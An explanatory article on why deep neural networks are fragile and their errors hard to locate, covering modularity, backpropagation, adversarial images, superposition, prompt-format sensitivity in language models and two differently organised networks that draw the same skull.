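# Why Deep Networks Are Fragile and Their Errors Hard to Locate

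## What a module is and what it means to locate a fault

A deep neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, arranged in layers and joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It feeds the network many examples and changes all the weights together, a little at a time, until the outputs are mostly right. These networks recognise images, translate, write programs and hold conversations. They are fragile, meaning that a small change to the input, the weights or the training can cause a large change in behaviour. Engineers also have difficulty with localisation, which means identifying the component responsible for a behaviour, including a wrong answer. Both problems depend on whether a network has modules, which are parts that each do an identifiable job and that an engineer can change or remove with little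 effect on other jobs.

### A faulty line and a wrong sum

In February 2014 Apple released a security update for iPhones with almost no explanation. The security blog ImperialViolet, in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), traced the problem to one duplicated line in one named function. The function checks a signature by which a server proves that it holds the right key. After each preparatory step comes a test that jumps to the end of the function if the step has failed. Simplified, the code ran like this:

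```
if (first step fails)    goto fail
if (second step fails)   goto fail
    goto fail
check the signature
fail: return the error code
```

No test controls the third jump, even though it is indented as if one did. The program therefore always skips the signature check, and it returns the code for success because the preceding step succeeded. A server could sign with the wrong key, or not sign at all, and most software on Apple's systems would accept the connection. The duplicated line is a fault in the program's control structure, which is whatever determines which computations a system carries out and when. In a program, it consists of branches and calls, which an engineer can read.

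Ordinary software can also be fragile, and its faults can take a long time to find. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made a query return duplicate rows, which pushed a configuration file past a limit of 200 entries, and a module that read the file halted on an error its code did not handle. The engineers at first suspected an attack and needed about three hours to restore most traffic. People can disagree about whether the real fault was the query, the limit or the unhandled error, but each is a piece of text with a known place in the program.

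A language model's wrong answer to a sum does not come from any such text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found no subtraction procedure. About 200 neurons in each of the model's 16 later layers did most of the computation, and most of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb. One, for example, was active when the result lay between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of the answers that fitted its rule, and together they gave 158 the highest score. To see why the model sometimes fails, the researchers compared 50 prompts it had answered correctly with 50 it had got wrong. On average, the failed prompts had more of these rules of thumb, but their combined effect in favour of the right number was slightly weaker.

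Llama3-8B carries out the same sequence of arithmetic operations on every prompt of a given length. Which neurons become active, and how strongly, depends on the prompt. A network's control structure therefore consists of its weights and the activations they produce, and it contains no line of code that a programmer could delete to correct a wrong sum.

Researchers can sometimes trace a network's arithmetic error to the step that failed, though they are still some way from finding a component that one could repair. *Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence*, in Communications of the ACM, therefore draws too strong a contrast for arithmetic. It says that the operator of a program finds the responsible code segment, while the operator of a network sees a huge matrix of weights whose relation to the error is "totally opaque". *The Shape of Addition* (2026) separates wrong sums in which the model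 added the digits correctly but mishandled a carry from wrong sums of other kinds. Inside the model, the carry errors lie close to the boundary between neighbouring answers, while the others scatter. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), the errors that some models make at hard carries resemble independent coin flips. If each of *n* such carries goes wrong with probability *p*, the whole sum comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, a tidier arrangement than a collection of rules of thumb.

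### Near-decomposability and hidden decisions

The standard account of why parts make a system easier to understand comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. In 1962 he described nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak, but not zero, between parts. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Over a short period each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period it responds only to their overall state, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures.

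Simon also used the example of a safe to show how much separate parts speed up a search. Opening a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each takes about fifty billion billion attempts by trial and error. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, it takes about 500. Finding a fault in a modular program is like opening the clicking safe, because an engineer can test one part at a time.

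Near-decomposability describes a system that already has parts. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how a designer should choose them. His test case was a small program that takes lines of text, forms every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The obvious design makes each processing step a module. Every module then depends on how the lines are stored in memory, so changing the storage format means changing them all. Parnas preferred modules that each hide one design decision from the rest. If only one module depends on how lines are stored, a new format requires changes only to that module.

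He added that the two designs might turn into identical machine code. The modules exist in the versions of the program that people use to understand and change it, and they need not appear in the running version. A trained network has only a running version. Its weights were not produced from a designer's text, so anyone who wants to find its modules must recover them from measurements.

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) divides measurements of modularity into two families, structural and functional. A network is structurally modular when its neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular when different parts of it do separable work. Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity.

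Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether modular wiring leads to specialised function, using two joined subnetworks of 100 neurons each. Each subnetwork received an image of a handwritten digit, and the whole network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even. The subnetworks needed to exchange only one bit, so each could have specialised in its own digit. The researchers varied the number of connections between them and measured the modularity of the wiring with a standard score, *Q*, which here ranges from 0 for full interconnection to 0.5 for none. On two of their three tests of specialisation, the subnetworks began to specialise only above *Q* = 0.49, when fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained. At *Q* = 0.35, which looks quite modular on a wiring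 diagram, there was little or no specialisation. The network was tiny and the task artificial, so the threshold will not carry over to a language model, but the warning against inferring what parts of a network do from how they are wired probably applies there too.

The functional modules found in a network can depend on how function is measured. Lange and colleagues grouped the neurons of small image classifiers twice, once by the inputs that drove them and once by their effect on the output, and the two groupings agreed poorly.

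### The parts of a transformer and the tests on them

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and produces one number, its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and "activation" also refers to the list of numbers a layer produces. Information can be stored in a single entry of this list or along a direction, such as "neuron 3 up and neuron 8 down by the same amount". A set of such directions spans a subspace.

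Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its results to it. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Blocks of neurons, called MLPs, then process each token separately. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final token, where the later MLPs produce the answer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

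Every component writes to the same stream, and every later component can read what it wrote. Parnas advised against this kind of design, in which all the parts depend on a common storage format. Through superposition, a layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things.

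The cases also use two other terms. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset.

Researchers test components mainly by interfering with them. In ablation, they set a component's activation to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that implemented one rule of thumb, accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The other rules preserved much of the ability. A small effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused, since other components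 may compensate.

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. For example, a researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =", records the activation of one component, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "226 − 68 =". If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the component carries something that the answer depends on.

Neither test alone establishes a module, because damage that ruins subtraction may ruin everything else too. Neurologists address this problem with the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only one function and damage to another part impairs only a different function. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applied this standard to recurrent networks (which process their input step by step) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing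 sets of neurons did not separate two unrelated tasks, giving a dissociation index of 0.00. Removing subspaces raised the index to 0.37, or to 0.47 with a more flexible choice of directions. A different type of network scored 0.59 when only neurons were removed. The first type shows that a module can exist without neurons of its own, which complicates the dispute over whether language models have modules.

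### Why training assigns blame but does not diagnose

It may seem odd that anyone has to search for the source of an error, when training itself works by assigning error to weights. The method is backpropagation. For each batch of examples the network produces its outputs, and a loss function turns their distance from the desired outputs into one number, *L*. The algorithm then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus, and computes for every weight *w* the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w*. Each weight moves a small step against its derivative:

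*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the step size. One backward pass computes each weight's share of the error, even when there are billions of weights. Computer scientists call this credit assignment.

A share of this kind measures sensitivity, the rate at which the loss would change if one weight moved slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Take a network with two weights in a row whose output is *w*₁*w*₂, and suppose the desired output is 4. With *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 1, the output is 3 and the squared error (*w*₁*w*₂ − 4)² is 1. The derivative is −2 for *w*₁ and −6 for *w*₂, so the second weight receives three times the blame, only because the first weight is three times as large. Raising *w*₁ to 4 would remove the error, but so would raising *w*₂ to 4/3, so we cannot say which weight was wrong. The loss also doesn't favour a tidy division of labour between the weights, since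 it is zero for any two weights whose product is 4.

Hod Lipson, whom Lange and colleagues quote, used this entanglement to define how localised a part's function is. The more a part's effect on the system depends on elements outside the part, the less localised its function is. The effect is a first derivative, and that effect's dependence on other parts is a second derivative. For the two weights above, the mixed second derivative is 4, but it would be zero if their effects were independent.

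Training makes faults even harder to diagnose because the final value of a weight is the sum of a very large number of small steps, taken for different examples, and the algorithm doesn't record which step served which purpose. An engineer can run backpropagation again on one mistake by the finished model, but the resulting sensitivities are spread over nearly every weight, and a step that corrects this answer may spoil others that rely on the same weights.

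### Where small changes enter, and three meanings of "where"

A small change can affect a network through its input, its weights or its training. A change to the input affects one answer. In an example from Communications of the ACM, small squares of masking tape on a stop sign caused a road-sign recogniser to classify it as a speed-limit sign. A change to the weights of a finished model affects every answer that depends on them. A change to the training, including fine-tuning, can produce a different network. For example, two networks trained on equally fair samples of the same population may disagree about the same input.

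The location of a behaviour also has three meanings, each tied to a test. The first is where information can be read, which researchers test by training a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to recover some fact from a layer's activations. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models a prompt that assigned values to two names, added filler text, and then asked for the first value. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong value after 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the final layer's residual stream still recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance. In most of these cases, the information had reached the last layer but the model did not use it.

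Locating a fault can also mean finding where removal does damage, which ablation tests, or where a change repairs the behaviour. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes such a repair. The experimenters took sums that a model had got wrong and copied in activations from matched runs in which the problem appeared as code or in words. Copying about 50 selected neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Because the copied activations came from runs that already contained what was needed, the repair identifies a place where a right answer can enter, but the wrong one may have arisen elsewhere.

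These distinctions hardly matter for Apple's duplicated line, because anyone who reads the line also knows what deleting it will do. In networks, the tests sometimes agree in part. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction that a probe had read changed a model's behaviour on 18 per cent of statements. The tests can also disagree outright. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe could read three quantities from small models trained on nested brackets, but removing two of them had almost no effect on performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from parts of the image representation that no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same parts changed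 the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

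## Small changes to the input: adversarial images and reworded prompts

Any driver could have seen the tape on the stop sign, but researchers can also make an image classifier fail with changes too small for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Language models have a milder form of the same weakness. A typing error in a prompt can lower their accuracy, and so can separating the prompt's examples with a question mark instead of another character.

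### The first adversarial images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept a trained network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that would make the network give *x* + *r* a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

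Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got about half of them right. Harmful changes are therefore a tiny minority of all possible changes, but for almost every image there is a small one that fools the network.

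The same changes also worked on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training images of digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They altered images to fool a network trained on the first half, and enlarged the alterations to a size of 0.1. These images fooled a network trained on the second half 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not have been caused by the particular images in one training set.

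### How small changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ *wᵢxᵢ*. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most *ε*. The best strategy is to add *ε* wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative, so that every pixel pushes the sum the same way. The total shift is

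*ε* · Σ |*wᵢ*| = *ε* · *m* · *n*

where *n* is the number of pixel values and *m* is the average size of a weight.

With *ε* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.05, the shift is 0.39 for a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels, which has 784 values. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the shift is about 75, although no pixel has moved by more than a hundredth of its range. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about *ε* · *m* · √*n*, which is 0.014 for the digit and 0.19 for the photograph. Weights tend to be smaller when a neuron has more inputs. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, the attacker's shift still grows with √*n*, while the random one stays the same.

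For a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the signs of the weights with the signs of the loss's derivatives with respect to the pixels, which one backward pass supplies:

*x* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

They tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. With *ε* = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

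The linear classifier shows that adversarial examples do not require depth. It is less certain that the same sum of small contributions explains them in deep networks, because that explanation assumes a network is nearly linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction, so the assumption is false in its strict form. The one-step attack based on it still works, probably because neighbouring pieces have similar enough slopes for the small contributions to accumulate.

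### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

To explain why training gives the pixels those weights, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights pick up real patterns. They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, with an average of zero across images. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

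Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image they picked a target class at random, made a tiny change that caused a standard network to choose that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

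Some of that accuracy could have come from visible features that the changes had shifted slightly. In a stricter version of the experiment, all images from the same original class received the same wrong label, so relying on anything visible would lead to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right, which it could have learned only from the imperceptible changes. Non-robust features also explain why adversarial images transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs rely on similar patterns.

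The changes that make an image adversarial may be partly meaningful to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that several networks produced for the same image. Much of the noise cancelled out, and in one case the shape of a frog appeared.

Other adversarial examples do look like plain defects. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots that are specific to one set of weights and involve no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Changing the weights might fix a blind spot, but a network that relies on a non-robust feature is doing what its training rewarded, so the fix has to come from the data or the training objective.

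### Interference between features

A third explanation starts from superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, then reading feature *j* from the layer gives

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*), summed over all *i* other than *j*

The second term is interference, which stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can increase it by activating many features slightly, since the small effects add up as they do with pixels. If 100 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 shifts the reading of *j* by 0.5.

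In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in tiny networks that had to name the class with the most evidence in its favour. Simple addition on the input gives the right answer, so they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the true class. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks closely followed the direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

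These networks also suggest that correlations in the data affect how often attacks transfer, by shaping how each network arranges its features. When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the features differently, and attacks transferred between networks 5 per cent of the time. Strong correlations in the inputs forced almost the same arrangement in every run, and transfer rose to 98 per cent.

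The evidence from realistic image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the true and target ones. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks on the networks with wider layers still succeeded, so something other than overlap between classes must explain most of the form of those attacks. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

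If interference causes the weakness, training a network to resist attack should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found this reduction in small models that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, and found less direct evidence of it in an image classifier, ResNet18. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the small-model experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Training against attacks made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, which a permitted change could easily overwhelm.

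Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer represents before and after a network is trained to resist attacks. On ten-class problems the number fell by up to 60 per cent, but on two-class problems it as much as doubled, even though robustness improved. The number of features therefore cannot determine vulnerability by itself. How the features overlap probably matters more, which would also fit Gorton and Lewis's finding that their robust models often resisted attack better than their level of superposition predicted.

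### Training against the worst case

The standard defence, adversarial training, changes the objective. Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within reach of an attacker:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over permitted *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

At each step, the procedure searches for the most damaging change *δ* to each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. For a linear classifier, this search has an exact solution. The most damaging change reduces the margin of a correct decision by *ε* · Σ |*wᵢ*|, so training favours weights that keep this sum small. Deep networks have no such formula, so the search needs extra backward passes, which slow training.

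Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial digits, and its error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left that error between 86 and 91 per cent. But they tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used in training. An attacker can also take many smaller steps, recomputing the derivatives each time, and this may fool a network that withstands the one-step attack.

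Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The 63.3 per cent accuracy in the relabelling experiment gives an idea of how much real information non-robust features carry, and a network that ignores them loses that information. How much accuracy falls depends on how much of the useful information in a task is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues derived such a loss mathematically for two overlapping clusters of data. They also constructed a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it. On Goodfellow and colleagues' digits, however, adversarial training slightly reduced the error on clean images, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent.

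### Harmless changes to a prompt

Researchers have found large effects in language models without searching for the worst possible change. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a comparison found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than the less capable GPT-3.5, but still sensitive to it.

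Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, gave models some worked examples before the real question and tried 30 different characters as the separator between examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 79 per cent with "@" and 33 per cent with "?".

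Newer models do better, though not on every kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests in ways that left the right answer unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the tests.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
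|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray characters lowered the small Llama model's score by a fifth but barely affected the two commercial models, both from 2025. Typing errors still lowered the commercial models' scores. Each figure is the worst of several results, so chance variation makes it somewhat too large. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and it might have coped with more of the changes if it had reasoned for longer.

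Average accuracy can hide this kind of fragility. Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly only in wording A and question 2 correctly only in wording B. It scores 50 per cent in both wordings, although every answer depends on the wording. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts. The first comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second comes from answers to the same question changing between right and wrong. In the example, the second part is 100 per cent of the variation. In their tests, it reached about half for some models. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate this effect from ordinary randomness.

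*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models acting as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. It scored robustness to rewording as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so the score would not reflect the changes in the example above. It combined this score with measures of consistency and calibration, and found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster.

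Some behaviour hardly depends on wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when rain starts to fall on both. The models' choices showed no statistically reliable shift across 262 pairs of original and paraphrased questions. The paraphrases had passed a strict check that they kept the original meaning, and they contained no typing errors or odd separators, which do more damage in the other experiments.

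### Gradual decline and human illusions

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) reports that accuracy falls smoothly as images move away from the training data, sometimes about as quickly as human accuracy does, rather than collapsing suddenly as the word "fragile" suggests. Lohn thinks the greater problem is that networks fail too often on familiar inputs. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in a hundred attempts, while aviation's strictest standard allows about one failure in a billion hours.

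This is compatible with adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks tolerated heavy random noise but failed completely under a much smaller change chosen to cause errors. Tests on naturally shifted images measure something closer to tolerance of random noise, and they are the better guide where nobody is trying to cause an error.

People make perceptual errors too. *Fragility in AIs Using Artificial Neural Networks*, in Communications of the ACM, shows concentric circles that look like spirals because small rectangles are tilted, and describes a woman who mistook a closed umbrella in a photograph for an assault rifle. The article notes that people look again when they are unsure, and recommends that low confidence in a network trigger a similar second look. This remedy is harder to apply to adversarial images, because Goodfellow and colleagues' network was on average 97.6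 per cent confident in its wrong answers.

### Does the error enter at one layer?

A linear classifier has only one layer, so the error must arise there, but it is spread over all the weights. In the photograph example, each of the 150,528 pixel values contributes 0.0005 to a total shift of about 75, so correcting any one weight would change almost nothing.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a small change to its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. The product of all eight limits is about 790,000, so an invisible change to an image could grow enough to alter the network's output even if each layer enlarged it only moderately. The real enlargement may be far smaller, because the change that one layer enlarges most may not be the one that the next layer enlarges most. Gorton and Lewis also argue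 that errors accumulate, because interference in one layer becomes part of the input to the next.

Attempts to repair networks do not show that any one layer is at fault either. Szegedy and colleagues improved their network only when they generated adversarial changes for the output of every layer, and changes to the higher layers seemed the most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues used a different type of network and usually got better results by altering only the input. Bereska and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the early layers of ResNet-18 had lost up to half of their features, while the deep layers represented up to four times as many as before.

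In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on the clean image and copies its activations into the run on the altered one. If each layer receives its input only from the layer before, copying a complete layer restores the right answer whichever layer is chosen, because every later layer then computes what it did for the clean image. The test therefore helps locate the error only when the researcher copies some of a layer's neurons or directions. If the error is made of thousands of small contributions, the researcher may have to copy a great many neurons or directions before the answer changes back.

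## Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can't see everything a neuron in an image classifier does, because they can't show the classifier every possible photograph. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to examine completely. Each network draws a single picture and takes only positions in that picture as input. Two of the networks draw the same skull. Visitors to a website bred one of them, and the researchers trained the other by gradient descent, the ordinary training method. The skulls look identical, but the neurons that produce them behave differently. The researchers therefore argue that a large language model may be badly organised inside however well it performs.

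### Every neuron as a picture

The network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position *x* and vertical position *y*, each from −1 to 1, its distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture.

Each neuron also produces one number per pixel, so colouring the pixels by that number gives a map of everything the neuron does. A neuron in these networks can compute 2*e*^(−*x*²) − 1, for example, which has the same value at *x* and −*x* (0.56 at both 0.5 and −0.5), so the left half of its map mirrors the right. If later neurons receive *x* only through symmetric neurons like this one, their maps are symmetric too. A network built this way needs only one mechanism to draw both eye sockets.

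### Breeding one skull and training another

The website, Picbreeder, showed a user 15 pictures, and the user chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by combining the parents' networks and making random changes, such as altering a weight or adding a neuron or a connection. The networks started small and grew over the generations. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody had to be aiming for a skull. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before anything looked like a skull.

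The evolved network has irregular wiring, in which some connections skip several steps of the computation. Kumar and colleagues first gave this wiring random weights and trained it to draw the skull, but all three attempts got stuck on poor pictures. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one, where each layer passes numbers only to the next. They sorted the neurons so that each came after the neurons it depends on, then grouped them into layers. Where a connection skipped layers, they inserted neurons that copy the value forward. The converted network performs the same computation as the original.

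For the comparison, they took the same layers and functions, set new random weights, and trained the network to minimise

*L* = average over all pixels of (predicted colour − target colour)²

The network was trained for 100,000 steps to reproduce the evolved skull on a grid of 256 × 256 pixels. A tidy solution was guaranteed to exist, because the evolved network's weights would have fitted into the trained network.

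### What the neurons do, and what each weight controls

In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Its layered version contains only 24 distinct neuron maps, because many neurons copy earlier ones. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's maps show fine, irregular patterns. The left and right halves of these maps differ through all 12 hidden layers and match only in the final output.

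To find out what individual weights control, Kumar and colleagues used weight sweeps, in which they moved one weight through a range of values, kept the others fixed, and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the skull and usually break its symmetry. The researchers found the same contrast in networks that draw an apple. One weight in the evolved network swings the stem around the top of the fruit, while in the trained network a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

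The researchers chose to print sweeps that showed each network at its best but were still typical of it, and they published the complete set. A separate team, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), has since replaced visual judgement with a score in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each non-zero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the result still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. They trained networks by gradient descent and removed most of the weights using three standard methods, and these networks all scored 0 on a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Networks produced by a fourth method, which removes neurons whose maps nearly duplicate another's in the same layer, scored above zero on all three. But a weight that does almost nothing passes this test as easily as one that controls the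 mouth, so the score measures robustness more directly than organisation.

### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call a network's internal organisation fractured when several disconnected mechanisms handle what could be one concept, as when the network computes the two halves of a symmetric skull separately. They call it entangled when behaviours that should be independent affect one another, as the apple's size and stem do. The opposite of fractured is unified, meaning that the network reuses one mechanism wherever the concept applies, and the opposite of entangled is factored, meaning that it controls independent behaviours separately. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that ordinary gradient training tends to produce fractured and entangled organisation.

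In a fractured network, an engineer can repair a fault in one place and wrongly assume the repair applies everywhere. If both eye sockets come out too small, one correction enlarges both in a unified network, but a fractured network needs a separate correction for each. An engineer who corrected only the left socket would see the remaining error in the picture, but a similar error in a language model is easy to miss. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that counts bricks and apples by unrelated mechanisms. An engineer could find the cause of a mistake in counting bricks, correct it, confirm the correction on more bricks, and leave the same mistake in place for apples. Parnas advised programmers to keep each design decision within a single module to avoid the corresponding problem in programs.

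Entanglement makes it hard to isolate a cause. If changing one weight enlarges the socket but also bends the jaw, the engineer cannot use that weight to repair the socket without changing the jaw. Ablation is also less informative, because removing almost anything damages almost everything. Fracture and entanglement can occur separately. A network with two clean copies of the same adding routine would be fractured but not entangled, and an engineer who knew about both copies could safely repair each.

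### Can equal outputs hide different insides?

The argument from the skull to large models has three premises:

1. Networks with the same outputs can be organised differently inside.
2. A fixed training objective does not reward tidy organisation.
3. Developers train large models in a relevantly similar way.

The skull pair proves that equal outputs do not fix the internal organisation. Machine learning researchers already knew a weaker version of this. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a problem they called underspecification. They trained groups of models that differed only in random choices such as the starting weights. The models in a group scored about equally on ordinary test data but differently on harder tests, such as photographs of eyes from a type of camera missing from the training data. The two skull networks agree on essentially every pixel, so even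 a harder test of their outputs could not tell them apart. Their difference appears only when someone changes the weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same distinction in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent in everything observed and still disagree under intervention. This matters to developers because fine-tuning is an intervention on the weights.

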